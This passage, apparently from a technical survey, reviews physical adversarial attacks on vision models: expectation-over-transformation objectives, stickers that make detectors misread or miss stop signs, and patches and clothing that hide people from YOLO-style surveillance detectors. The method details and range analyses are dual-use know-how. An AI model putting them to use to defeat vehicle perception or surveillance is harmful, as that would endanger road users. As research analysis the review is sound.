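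Sampling adds to the problem. If one kind of view makes up 1% of T, about two in three freshly drawn batches of 40 contain none. When such a view does appear, it contributes only one of the batch's 40 gradients.

Later attacks provide some evidence that such gaps occur. In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) mapped the views from which detectors still found simulated cars covered in adversarial camouflage. Three camouflage methods based on EOT failed at similar combinations of direction and camera height. Lou and colleagues attribute this to the car's shape and its uncamouflaged parts, which make some views hard for any pattern. They argue that gradients from the easy views dominate early on and pull the texture towards a solution that never works in the hard ones.

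The alternative is to optimise for the worst view:

maximise over x′ the minimum over t in T of log P(y* | t(x′))

Texture B does much better on this objective, since its worst view scores −0.248 and A's scores −4.6. But the worst view changes whenever the texture does, so an optimiser that only works on the current worst view can jump back and forth between views without settling.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, compromise by giving each type of transformation a weight. They alternate between improving the perturbation and raising the weights of the transformations under which it is least effective. A penalty keeps the weights from drifting too far from equal. If the penalty is extremely strong, the weights stay equal and the method is the same as EOT, while without a penalty it optimizes only for the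 worst case.

They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures, without printing anything. Each picture came in six versions: the original, two mirror images, a crop and two changes of brightness or contrast. Against one of their four classifiers, the equal-weights attack succeeded on 87.3% of all versions, but it succeeded on all six versions for only 56.5% of pictures. Adjusting the weights raised these figures to 88.6% and 63.6%, though it made the attack slightly weaker on the easier versions. The classifier's accuracy rose from 7.7% to 8.5% on the originals and fell from 21.9% to 14.8% on the horizontally flipped pictures.

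Only one comparison here includes manufactured objects, and it concerns shape. In *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022) bent the surfaces of 3D models to fool networks that process point clouds, which are sets of measured points on an object's surface. At each step, they searched for several different rotations that weakened the attack most, and optimised against those instead of the random rotations used in EOT. In simulation, this raised the success rate against three networks by 6 to 10 percentage points. They then printed and scanned 50 objects made with each method. The success rate was 80.1% with the worst-case rotations and 72.4% with EOT. That gap is equivalent to about four objects in 50, so it is weak evidence alone, but it agrees with the simulations. The experiments didn't involve a camera, and a pattern of colours might behave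 differently.

Searching for the worst view of a car means rendering many candidate images at every step, and a short search may miss it. Lou and colleagues avoid the search by dividing the conditions into bins and keeping a running difficulty score s<sub>i</sub> for each bin i. They sample each bin with probability proportional to exp(s<sub>i</sub>/τ). Sampling is nearly uniform at high τ, as in EOT, and concentrates on the hardest bins as τ falls. They prove that this is equivalent to minimising a smooth upper bound on the worst loss. The proof requires scores that match the current losses, but their scores also average in past losses, so the equivalence is approximate in practice.

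The best objective for an attacker depends on how the system uses its images. If a car takes a majority vote over recent frames, as Lu and colleagues proposed, a pattern that works in most frames may be enough, so the average is a sensible goal. If one correct frame is enough to trigger the brakes, the worst view matters more. But a worst-case objective is much more sensitive to the choice of T. If T contains one view in which no pattern can work, the minimum stays low even if the attacker improves every other view. With EOT, that view lowers the average only a little, and improving the other views still raises it.

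## Stickers on a stop sign, from the laboratory to the road

The printed turtle worked from almost any direction, but only within a narrow range of distances. A road sign poses roughly the opposite problem, because a driver sees it mostly from the front while its image grows many times larger as the car approaches. Eykholt and colleagues designed stickers for this case with a method called Robust Physical Perturbations. It works like EOT, except that some of the views it averages over are photographs of a real sign.

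### What each term does

The method looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

M is now a mask, Tᵢ an alignment function, NPS the non-printability score and y* the target label.

Averaging over the xᵢ, which are pictures of the sign, accounts for changes in distance, angle and light. Eykholt and colleagues photographed signs under varied conditions, then applied random crops, brightness changes and geometric distortions by computer. They used real photographs because they expected simulation to miss some physical effects.

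The alignment function Tᵢ moves the sticker with the sign. If the sign in picture i is half the size and tilted by 10 degrees, Tᵢ halves the sticker's size and tilts it by 10 degrees too. Without it, the optimiser would be adjusting a sticker that slid around on the sign from one picture to the next.

The mask M keeps the perturbation off the background and sets the shape of the stickers, which Eykholt and colleagues made to look like graffiti. They found that the stickers' position mattered, and chose it in two steps. First they let the perturbation cover the whole sign but penalised the sum of all the changes (the L1 norm), which favours a few large changes over many small ones. The large changes gathered where the classifier was most vulnerable. Then they put the mask over those areas and optimised again with a squared-distance penalty (the L2 norm).

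The first term limits the size of the change, with λ low enough for the camera to register the pattern.

The non-printability score handles fabrication. It comes from earlier work on printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition:

NPS = Σ over colours p̂ in the pattern of ∏ over printable colours p of |p̂ − p|

Suppose a printer can produce only three greys, with values 0, 0.5 and 1. A cell with the value 0.5 adds nothing to the score, and a cell with the value 0.25 adds 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.05. Because most of the distances between colours are below 1, a long list of printable colours makes the product tiny for every colour, even those the printer can't produce. This flaw mattered little for the best-known stickers, which were black and white.

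### Fifteen photographs and a slow drive

Eykholt and colleagues trained two sign classifiers and ran white-box attacks on both. LISA-CNN, a small network, classified 17 types of American signs with 91% accuracy on its test set. GTSRB-CNN was trained on German signs, with American stop signs replacing the German ones, and was 95.7% accurate. The attacks aimed to make LISA-CNN classify a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" and GTSRB-CNN classify it as "Speed Limit 80".

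In the laboratory test, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions. Seven were directly in front of it, from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away. The others were up to 20 feet away at 15 degrees to the side, up to 10 feet away at 30 degrees, and only 5 feet away at 45 and 60 degrees. For the drive-by test, they filmed with a phone from a car, starting about 250 feet away and driving straight towards the sign at up to 20 mph. They classified every tenth frame because they assumed a car would skip frames and combine the results by vote. Using every fifteenth frame made no significant difference.

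| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Photographs given the target label | Drive-by frames given the target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Stickers reading "LOVE" and "HATE" | LISA-CNN | 10 of 15 | – |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |

LISA-CNN recognised the clean sign in every photograph and every sampled frame, so ordinary errors don't inflate the attack's success rates. But the stickers' 100% success rate is based on only 15 photographs, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 82%. Some of the 15 were close calls. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 37% and "Stop" 31%. At 15 feet and beyond, it always gave the target label at least 67%.

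The "LOVE" and "HATE" stickers failed four times at 5 feet and once at 10 feet, and worked in every photograph from further away. Most of the printed images that Lu and colleagues tested in 2017 did the opposite, losing their effect as the camera moved back. Coarse stickers optimised over many distances evidently don't have to lose their effect within 12 metres.

### What the cropping hid

Eykholt and colleagues cropped every photograph by hand to match the clean pictures used in the optimisation, so neither classifier had to find the sign. In October 2017, Lu and colleagues criticised this cropping for removing most of the effect of distance.

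Both classifiers took images of 32 by 32 pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 76 cm wide spans about 500 pixels at 5 feet and 62 pixels at 40 feet. Even the most distant laboratory photograph therefore had more detail than the classifier could use, and after resizing, the near and far signs were about equally sharp. The sign would have covered fewer than 32 pixels only in the drive-by test, beyond about 24 metres.

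Lu and colleagues also criticized the crop because each prediction in the YOLO detector draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels, so an attacker may have to change more pixels than in a 32-pixel image. They added that a detector processes the sign's surroundings, which the crop had removed.

Lu and colleagues then ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the photographs and videos of the altered signs. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one. Both detectors found every altered sign in the published photographs. In the videos, they detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues gave no counts because they considered the effect too strong to need a significance test.

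But the experiment changed two things at once. YOLO and Faster R-CNN are detectors rather than classifiers, and the stickers had never been optimised against either network. Adversarial patterns often fail to transfer even between classifiers. The result therefore shows that these stickers were no threat to these detectors, but leaves open whether stickers made for a detector would work. Lu and colleagues did not claim that detectors were immune.

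Eykholt and colleagues later repeated the sticker test with a pseudo-random crop that kept most of the sign in view. The target label's share fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, but the classifiers still misclassified the sign 90% and 100% of the time. The exact crop therefore affected which wrong label the classifiers output much more than whether they misclassified the sign.

### Signs made for detectors

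Two months later, three of the four objectors, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), answered their own challenge in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each. Using the frames from 12 videos, they searched for a single pattern that lowered the highest stop-sign score Faster R-CNN gave to any box, averaged over frames. They made three such patterns, which all reliably fooled the detector when pasted into videos. When they printed the patterns and stuck them to a real sign, two fooled it only occasionally. The third, which had by far the most extreme colours and shapes, did better, but they noted that poor contrast between the sign and a tree behind it may have helped.

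Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted their own method to YOLO v2, with three main changes.

The first was the loss. YOLO v2 divides the image into a 19 by 19 grid and predicts five boxes in each cell, 1,805 in total, and a detection in any one of them is enough to find the sign. Their loss is therefore the highest stop-sign probability across all the boxes, and the optimiser lowers it until it is below the detection threshold.

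The second change was to place and rotate the sign at random in every round of the optimisation, because their early patterns had failed as soon as the sign moved to another part of the image, as Lu and colleagues had predicted. They simulated the rotations instead of photographing them because aligning the sticker with real photographs had become too complicated.

Finally, they replaced the first term of the objective with total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring cells of the pattern:

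TV(δ) = Σ |δ at (i+1, j) − δ at (i, j)| + |δ at (i, j+1) − δ at (i, j)|

The new penalty applies at every cell of a fine checkerboard but only along the edges of a large block of one colour, so it favours smoother patterns. These worked from further away than the speckled patterns the original penalty had produced, which faded with distance.

They filmed from 30 feet (9 metres) until the sign left the picture, and counted the frames in which the detector reported no stop sign:

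| Pattern, made against YOLO v2 | YOLO v2 indoors | YOLO v2 outdoors | Faster R-CNN indoors | Faster R-CNN outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Two stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

These rates come without a matching rate for a clean sign. The Faster R-CNN figures may also overstate the attack's success, because that version reported an object only when it was at least 80% confident. The stickers worked especially poorly when part of the sign was out of frame. Eykholt and colleagues also saw the patterns fail in poor light, at sharp angles and from far away, when the camera could make out only the sign's shape, general colour and lettering. They suggested that an attack for such conditions would have to change those features, for instance by attaching something to the sign's edge to alter its outline.

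In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) attacked Faster R-CNN directly. Several proposed regions can cover the same sign, so the researchers had to fool the classifier in all of them. The detector discards overlapping regions in a process with no usable gradient, so they ran the first stage normally, treated the surviving regions as fixed, and computed gradients only through the second stage. They repeated this at every optimization step because the regions change with the pattern on the sign.

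Chen and colleagues ran their indoor test from the same 15 positions as the original sticker test. Faster R-CNN labelled a sign designed to be detected as a person "person" in 87% of the photographs, and gave "stop sign" as its top answer in only one. A sign designed to be detected as a sports ball got that label in 40%. All three of their strong patterns failed at 5 feet and 60 degrees, where Faster R-CNN recognised them as stop signs. Chen and colleagues had not simulated oblique views when making the patterns.

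Their drive-by test is more convincing than the earlier ones because they put an unaltered sign next to the altered one. They drove towards both from about 200 feet (61 metres) at 5 to 15 mph, and Faster R-CNN detected the unaltered sign in every frame of all three videos. In the 405 frames showing the "person" sign, it identified that sign as a stop sign once and as a person 190 times, and it found nothing there in the other 214. It never recognised the other two altered signs as stop signs, in 445 frames of one and 367 of the other.

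By the spring of 2018, researchers had answered Lu and colleagues by showing that a printed pattern could hide a stop sign from a standard detector throughout a car's approach. The pattern still worked mainly on the network it was designed for. When Chen and colleagues tried their indoor photographs on seven other detectors, six found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the untargeted pattern. The "person" pattern transferred better, with three of the seven detectors finding a stop sign in four photographs or fewer.

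### Different patterns for near and far

An attack on a moving car has to work before the car needs to start braking. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, cite a braking distance of 20 metres for a car at 60 km/h on a dry road, so a sign that a detector misses only within 9 or 12 metres might not matter at that speed. They tested patterns at 5 to 25 metres and up to 60 degrees to the side, in sun and under cloud. Some patterns hid a real stop sign, and others were posters that a detector mistook for one.

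Realistic backgrounds helped the hiding attack most. Detectors learn from pictures of stop signs on poles beside roads, and are harder to fool when the scene looks right. Zhao and colleagues therefore searched the web for street scenes and pasted the sign in at a plausible place, size and angle. On straight approaches from 25 to 5 metres, this raised the success rate from 31% to 53% against YOLO v3 and from 43% to 67% against Faster R-CNN.

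Another term in the loss pushed the detector's internal features for the altered sign away from those for a clean sign, so that the pattern disrupted recognition before the final layer. This raised the attack's success rate against YOLO v3 from 53% to 60%. They also limited colour saturation because they had found that printers reproduce dull colours more accurately.

The same experiments show how much indoor tests can overstate an attack's success. Against YOLO v3, a hiding pattern succeeded in 100% of frames indoors with the sign off its pole, 92.4% indoors with a pole, and 53% outdoors with a pole. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference between indoors and outdoors to the background, but when they changed only the background in digital images, success fell from 89% to 73%. That is less than half of the drop they measured with real signs, so daylight or something else outdoors probably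 caused much of the difference.

For the false stop sign, they made a nested pattern. YOLO v3 looks for large, medium and small objects separately, and its search for small objects is the easiest to fool because it relies on the fewest pixels. From far away, the whole poster is a small object. From close up, only its centre is. The optimiser therefore changed the whole poster when it appeared small in the simulated view, and only the centre when it appeared large:

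- apparent size at or below the threshold: update every cell
- apparent size above the threshold: update the central cells only

On a cloudy day, this poster was recognised as a stop sign in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres from every angle tested, and in over 80% from straight ahead at up to 25 metres. In sunshine, reflections made its success rate fall rapidly beyond 15 metres.

The hiding attack, by contrast, worked better at longer distances, averaging 89% success at 20 to 25 metres and 70% at 10 to 15 metres. Part of that difference may come from distant signs that the detector would have missed anyway, since the count includes every frame. In road tests at about 30 km/h, starting 25 metres away, the sign stayed hidden in 72% of frames on a straight road and 60% during a left turn at a crossroads.

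Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, extended the tests to 30 metres and to night-time, using a 40 km/h speed limit sign and YOLO v5. To the usual simulated effects they added blur for a shaking camera and reduced resolution for a distant sign. They also separated near and far views, but in the sampling rather than in the pattern. In 80% of the simulated views, the sign took up between a tenth and half of the image's width, or 64 to 320 pixels. In the other 20% it took up between a hundredth and a tenth, or about 6 to 64 pixels. The attack needed the small signs to work from far away, but too many of them could keep the optimisation from converging, because a tiny sign provides little information about how to change the pattern.

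They divided the test area into bands of distance and angle, up to 60 degrees on either side, and filmed more than 200 frames in each. The attack was strong in most bands and collapsed in a few, and the weak ones depended on what it was meant to do:

| Aim | Success in a daytime road test | Where it did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the sign | 96.5% | 50% from the front at 25–30 m under cloud; below 70% at 10–15 m at night |
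| Create a false sign | 60.5% | Almost no success beyond 25 m by day; very low within 10 m at night |
| Get any wrong label | 90.5% | Below 20% at 25–30 m and 30–45° under cloud; below 60% from the front at 15–20 m at night |
| Turn "40" into "60" | 92.9% | Steep fall beyond 20 m by day; almost no success within 10 m at night |

Jia and colleagues attribute many of the night-time failures to light reflecting off the sign and obscuring the pattern. Raising the sign from 1.5 to 5.5 metres increased the success rate for turning "40" into "60" from 3% to 57% at distances of 25 to 30 metres, but reduced it by 45% within 10 metres.

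The road test covered the easier part of this range, in sunshine, within 30 degrees of straight ahead and at 20 to 30 km/h. Its 92.9% success rate for turning "40" into "60" is higher than the stationary results suggest. On a sunny day with the sign at 1.5 metres, that attack worked in 54% of frames at 20 to 25 metres and 3% at 25 to 30 metres. Even if it had worked in every closer frame, the average over frames spaced evenly along the approach would be at most 76%. For this attack, Jia and colleagues count only frames in which the detector reads the clean sign correctly, which may have excluded many distant frames.

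Attacks that hid a sign also transferred to other detectors far better than attacks that changed its meaning. On four other detectors trained on the same collection of signs, the hiding pattern succeeded in 71% to 98% of frames, while the pattern for turning "40" into "60" succeeded in 0% to 59%. Jia and colleagues suggest that erasing a sign's features is easier than imitating those of another sign. Apart from their short trial with a production car, all of these experiments ran research models on recorded images, and no vehicle acted on the output.

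### Why not put a bag over the sign?

Attacks on detectors need large changes, which Wei and colleagues point out are very noticeable on something as uniform as a road sign. Chen and colleagues altered the entire red area of their stop sign but left the white lettering alone so that people could still read it. They conceded that a person would probably notice the alteration.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions whether anyone would bother with such stickers. Designing them takes expertise and effort, while an attacker could put a bag over the sign, knock it over, or cover it with a picture of a different sign. Signs also blow down, so a self-driving car has to cope with a missing stop sign anyway.

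This is a good argument against treating a hidden stop sign as a special danger. It is weaker when the attacker wants the sign to keep working for human drivers, who would notice a bag and might report it. Stickers that look like graffiti could stay up for months, but only if people ignore them. Attack success rates don't measure whether people do, because they cover only the detector's behavior.

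## Patches and clothing meant to hide people from detectors

Stop signs are nearly identical, but people vary in size, clothing, skin colour and posture, and they can face any direction and stand against almost any background. A patch that hides whoever carries it has to work across people and scenes, and keep working as viewing conditions change.

Methods for the first requirement came from digital attacks. In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced universal perturbations, single faint overlays that each make a classifier mislabel many different pictures. Brown and colleagues' Adversarial Patch, from the same year, is a small, conspicuous image optimised over many pictures, positions and sizes so that it can be placed almost anywhere in a scene. However, Athalye and colleagues had found in preliminary experiments that training on many pictures doesn't make a pattern persistent.

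In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) designed a patch about 40 cm square that a person could hold in front of the body to hide from the YOLO v2 detector. They varied both the people and the viewing conditions.

### One patch for many people

They started with the Inria dataset, a collection of pedestrian photographs, and ran YOLO v2 on it to find the people. This step needs no hand-labelled data, so an attacker could use footage from the very camera he wants to evade. They then pasted the current patch onto the centre of each person, rotated by up to 20 degrees either way, with random changes of size, brightness and contrast and some added noise. After running the detector again, they used its gradient to adjust the patch, and repeated the process with new images. The objective to minimise was

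L = L<sub>obj</sub> + α·NPS + β·TV

YOLO v2 gives every box an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object, and a separate score for each class. L<sub>obj</sub> is the highest objectness score in the image.

The non-printability score (NPS) adds up each cell's distance to the nearest printable colour. This avoids a flaw in the score that Eykholt and colleagues used, a product that shrinks as the list of printable colours grows.

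TV is total variation, the smoothness penalty that Eykholt and colleagues had also used against YOLO v2, in a slightly different form:

TV(p) = Σ √[(p at (i, j) − p at (i+1, j))² + (p at (i, j) − p at (i, j+1))²]

A patch of 100 by 100 cells, each black (0) or white (1), has a total variation of 100 if one half is black and the other white. The total variation is about 1,750 for a chessboard with squares ten cells wide and about 14,000 for one with single-cell squares. If the patch is 40 cm wide, a single cell is 4 mm wide and a ten-cell square is 4 cm wide. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the single cell shrinks to one pixel at 4 metres and the ten-cell square at 40 metres. The smoothness penalty therefore also favours detail that a camera can register from further away.

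Thys and colleagues tested several objectives on held-out Inria images, counting only people whom YOLO v2 had found without a patch:

| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Optimised to lower the "person" score | 77.6% |
| Optimised to lower the product of both scores | 39.3% |
| Optimised to lower objectness | 26.5% |

The noise patch hid 13% of people just by covering part of them. The best patch hid 74%, so its pattern accounts for most of the effect. Lowering the class score tended to make the detector label the person as something else. One patch, optimized partly to lower that score, ended up looking like a teddy bear, and the detector reported it as one. Such a patch depends on the detector having a teddy-bear class.

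This is good evidence of universality over people and scenes, because the patch had never been fitted to the test images. It is weaker evidence of persistence, because the experimenters pasted the patch into those images by computer, with the same kinds of random changes as in training. They also filmed a printed copy, but reported only that it seemed to work quite well and that holding it in the right place mattered. In training, the patch was always at the centre of the body, and most of the failures on the test images involved a patch placed elsewhere. The patch also transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

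### From cardboard to clothing

Cardboard stays flat, but a shirt folds and stretches as its wearer moves. Rotating or resizing a flat picture can't reproduce this. Xu and colleagues' Adversarial T-shirt (2020) modelled it with a thin-plate spline, a smooth warp controlled by a set of points on the cloth. Each point moves to a new position, and the spline bends the surface between them as gently as possible. A point u on the flat pattern moves to

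Au + b + Σ wₖ rₖ² log rₖ

where rₖ is the distance from u to control point k. The matrix A rotates and stretches the pattern, b shifts it, and the weights wₖ add the bending. If all the weights are zero, the cloth stays flat. Sampling many such warps during optimisation extends EOT from rigid objects to fabric.

Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, later found no advantage for the T-shirt over the cardboard patch. They put both published patterns on simulated clothing at equal size and viewed them from a raised camera. YOLO v2 missed 52.6% of people wearing the cardboard patch's 2019 pattern and 50.5% of those wearing the T-shirt pattern, compared with 17.0% for plain white. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cloth warp, because the patterns differ in other ways too, and the T-shirt's designers had worked with street-level views from the front. Testing the warp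 alone would require optimising the same pattern with and without it.

The sample behind these figures is also unclear. The paper describes 3,696 simulated images per pattern, but nearly all the published rates correspond to whole numbers out of 525. Neither pattern worked well against newer detectors. Small versions of YOLO v8, v10 and v12 still found at least 92% of the people wearing either pattern.

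Huang and colleagues covered about 85% of the body with their own pattern and optimised it on a 3D figure moving through sequences of postures. They also wanted the wearer to stay hidden from one frame to the next. Leaving aside a factor for the frame's place in the sequence, their loss gives each frame the weight

1 + λk

where k is roughly the number of consecutive frames just before it in which the person was hidden. Reappearing after five hidden frames therefore costs 1 + 5λ times as much as being visible in the first. In simulation, adding this term alone raised success against YOLO v5 from 82.8% to 85.4%, averaged over three runs.

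Long gaps in detection matter because many surveillance systems link detections across frames to follow a person. In simulated footage, a tracker called DeepSort lost the person for at most 10 frames in ordinary clothes and 74 in the adversarial clothes. SiamRPN++, which follows a person's appearance without running a detector again, was almost unaffected, with longest gaps of 6 and 8 frames respectively.

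Movement still made the printed garments less effective. Huang and colleagues filmed ten videos, five indoors and five outdoors, of a wearer performing six kinds of movement. YOLO v5 detected a person in ordinary clothes every time. In the adversarial clothes, it detected the person in 9% of cases when standing, 29% when swinging the arms and 36% when walking. AdvReal, an earlier clothing pattern, did worse in motion, and its wearer was detected 57% of the time when walking. Huang and colleagues explain that moving arms cover parts of the pattern and expose more of the body's shape. That explanation doesn't account for the rate of only 16% when running, but ten videos are too few to tell whether the difference is real.

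### People whom detectors miss without a patch

Detectors also lose sight of people who carry no pattern at all. Shams, Nassi and colleagues (2025), in *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras*, filmed a person standing still for a minute in each of 72 combinations of distance, angle and camera height. They repeated this in the laboratory, in the morning, in the afternoon and at night. For each video, they averaged the confidence of the boxes that the detector labelled as a person. These are the averages for YOLO v3 in the laboratory, with the camera 2.4 metres up:

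| Distance | Square to the camera (0°) | Turned by 45° | Side-on (90°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 5 m | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 10 m | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Many attack tests count a person as hidden when confidence is 0.5 or lower. At 5 metres, average confidence was above 0.5 for all eight directions in which the person stood, but at 10 metres it was below 0.5 for six of them. A test of an adversarial shirt at 10 metres would therefore need an ordinary shirt as a baseline. The averages may overstate the detector's performance, since they leave out frames in which it found nobody.

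Light had no consistent effect. With the camera at 1.8 metres and the person facing it directly from 10 metres away, YOLO v3 averaged 0.63 in the morning and 0.94 at night. Faster R-CNN did the opposite, averaging 0.99 or 1.0 by day and as low as 0.55 at night in some positions. A baseline measured on one detector, or at one time of day, therefore can't be used for another.

Shams and colleagues also used footage from three public places to map where each detector was weakest, then planned routes through those areas. On average, the routes reduced Faster R-CNN's highest confidence along the way from 0.80 to 0.71, so these weak spots alone offer only modest cover.

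If a study doesn't report how often the detector misses people in ordinary clothes, an adversarial pattern can seem far better suited to some conditions than it is. In simulated tests at 8 to 12 metres, the clothing that Huang and colleagues had optimised against YOLO v5 hid people in 34.6% of sunny views and 66.7% of clear-night views. But the detector also missed people in ordinary clothes, 5.6% of them in the sun and 30.6% at night. Subtracting those misses leaves 29 and 36 percentage points, so most of the apparent advantage at night came from the darkness.

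### Why near and far views favour different patterns

In *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) identify two reasons why patterns that hide people up close usually do badly at medium and long range.

Attackers usually simulate distance by shrinking the pattern, which leaves out the contrast lost in the air, the blur of the camera and the sharpening by its software. The patch is therefore optimised for images unlike those a real camera records at a distance. Cheng and colleagues' distant image converter adds these effects to the simulated views. Sharpening also differs between cameras, a separate problem that camera-independent patches address.

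The second cause is a conflict between the losses at different distances. A simplified model shows how it arises. Write the pattern as

p = L + H

where L is a blurred copy and H is the fine detail left over, which averages zero over each small block. From far away, each image pixel averages a whole block, so the camera records only L. From close up, it records L + H. Now suppose that making a block brighter helps the attack at close range and harms it at long range. EOT averages the two gradients, and if the close-range gradient is larger, the block gets brighter and the attack gets weaker from far away.

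Cheng and colleagues reduce the conflict by optimising the overall pattern for long distances and its fine textures for short ones, a method they call multi-frequency optimisation. In the simplified model, the far views determine L, and the near views then change H without affecting what a distant camera records. Zhao and colleagues had addressed the same problem in their false stop sign by reserving the centre of a poster for close views, but that takes up area, and a person's chest has less to spare.

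Separating the two scales doesn't completely remove the conflict. A nearby camera still records L, which may interfere with the fine detail, and where L is already close to black or white, the printer has little room to add detail. The resulting patterns still worked in physical tests against YOLO v5, Mask R-CNN and Deformable DETR, whose design is quite different from the other two. This suggests that the compromise doesn't depend on one network.

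In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) optimised camouflage clothing to evade drones. Rendering the wearer at four sizes during training, from 30% to 45% of the original, raised digital success against Faster R-CNN from 59.0% to 93.0%. The largest size is only 1.5 times the smallest, which is the change a camera would see if someone walked from 20 metres away to 30.

### The distances tested in 2026

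The physical tests published in 2026 cover very different ranges. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a printed patch called TriPatch.

| Pattern | Camera height | Distance | Amount tested | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriPatch, a 24 cm patch | Not reported | 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m | 20 trials at each of nine settings | Stronger at 1 to 1.5 m than at 0.5 m |
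| VFACamou, a shirt and trousers | Drone, height not reported | Varied, range not reported | One wearer, number of videos not reported | Plotted for five detectors |
| AdvSerial, printed clothing | 3 m indoors, 5 m outdoors | 5 to 30 m outdoors | Ten posture videos; 525 images for the overall rate | YOLO v5 missed the wearer in 392 of 525 images |

Yan, Hu and colleagues call 1.5 metres "far-range" for surveillance and conclude that TriPatch is robust to changes in distance. Their test can show that the patch survives printing and still works when someone close to the camera turns by 30 degrees, but it can't show much about surveillance, because a camera mounted 3 metres up is already about 1.7 metres from the chest of a person standing directly beneath it.

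The test also does little to check whether the patch still works when fine detail is lost. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a frame shrunk from 1,920 pixels to 640, the patch is 53 pixels wide at 1.5 metres and 8 at 10 metres. The patch may do worse at half a metre because so little of the body fits in the picture. If so, the improvement at 1 metre wouldn't indicate how well the patch works at 5. Twenty trials per setting also leave wide margins of error, since even 20 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of 86%.

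The VFACamou test is closer to how someone might use such clothing, since a drone filmed the wearer from changing directions and distances. But the success rate counts every frame in which the detector missed the person, and there is no matching rate for ordinary clothes. The training views came from at most 18 degrees above the horizontal. A drone 10 metres up has to be at least about 31 metres away to stay within that angle, so a closer or higher drone would film the wearer from angles that the optimisation didn't include.

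AdvSerial provides the strongest evidence about distance. The wearer walked from 5 to 30 metres away from a camera 5 metres up, in good and poor light, in both adversarial and ordinary clothes. In good light, the detectors stayed stable on ordinary clothes across their effective ranges, while YOLO v2 and v3 mostly gave the adversarial clothes a confidence below 0.5. Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR still found the wearer of the adversarial clothes fairly reliably up close but did worse at medium and long range. Poor light shortened the stable range for ordinary clothes by 2 to 5 metres. The paper shows these results as scatter plots without success rates for each distance, and its overall 75% combines different viewing conditions.

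Huang and colleagues suggest that a pattern can work better from further away, despite the loss of detail, because a distant person gives the detector less to work with, so a weaker disturbance is enough. The pixel counts fit this explanation. Based on the field of view they report, the camera's focal length is about 1,000 pixels, so a torso 50 cm wide spans about 17 pixels at 30 metres. If software shrinks the frame to the 416 pixels used in training, the torso spans fewer than 4. At that size, only the garment's broad areas of light and dark can have any effect, and the detector is already close to the limit of what it can find.

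Viewing direction caused sharper failures. In simulation, AdvSerial succeeded at least 95% of the time when the camera was behind the person, but the printed clothes designed to fool YOLO v2 and v3 failed almost completely in some sectors behind the wearer. The camera was only 3 metres away in that test, so a shortage of pixels can't explain the failures.

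## Painted vehicles under changing weather and light

No single surface of a car is visible from every side. A patch on the door disappears when the camera moves behind the car, and one on the roof is nearly invisible from street level. A pattern meant to hide a car from all directions therefore has to cover every panel.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *FCA*, compared their full-body texture with DAS, an earlier one that covered only the roof, bonnet and doors, and with a full-body version of DAS. They optimised their own texture against YOLO v3 and tested it on four other detectors. These are the percentages of simulated images in which each detector correctly found the car:

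| Texture | YOLO v5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 86.0% | 81.5% | 89.2% |
| CAMOU, a repeated tile | 74.0% | 69.6% | 73.8% | 76.4% |
| DAS, part of the body | 72.6% | 62.1% | 68.8% | 70.2% |
| DAS, full body | 60.5% | 51.4% | 49.9% | 52.1% |
| FCA, full body | 32.1% | 34.0% | 28.7% | 30.8% |

Covering the whole car with DAS reduced detection by a further 11 to 19 percentage points. Any unusual paint job might produce some of that reduction. In simulated tests reported in *RAUCA* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), a random full-body texture lowered YOLO v3's average precision from 70% to 62%, while the partial DAS texture lowered it to 64%.

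An attacker can cover a car by repeating one small tile or by designing a UV map, a flat layout of the car's surface, like an unfolded cardboard box. A tile has to work on every panel from every angle. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* that this is too demanding for a car, because its front, side and rear look so different. With a UV map, the optimiser can give the bonnet and the door different patterns, but the result fits only one model of car.

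Flat prints also stretch when wrapped around curved panels. Liu and colleagues reduce this by adjusting the map in 3D modelling software, working outwards from the centre of a surface. Some distortion always remains because a curved panel can't be flattened perfectly.

### From trial and error to gradients

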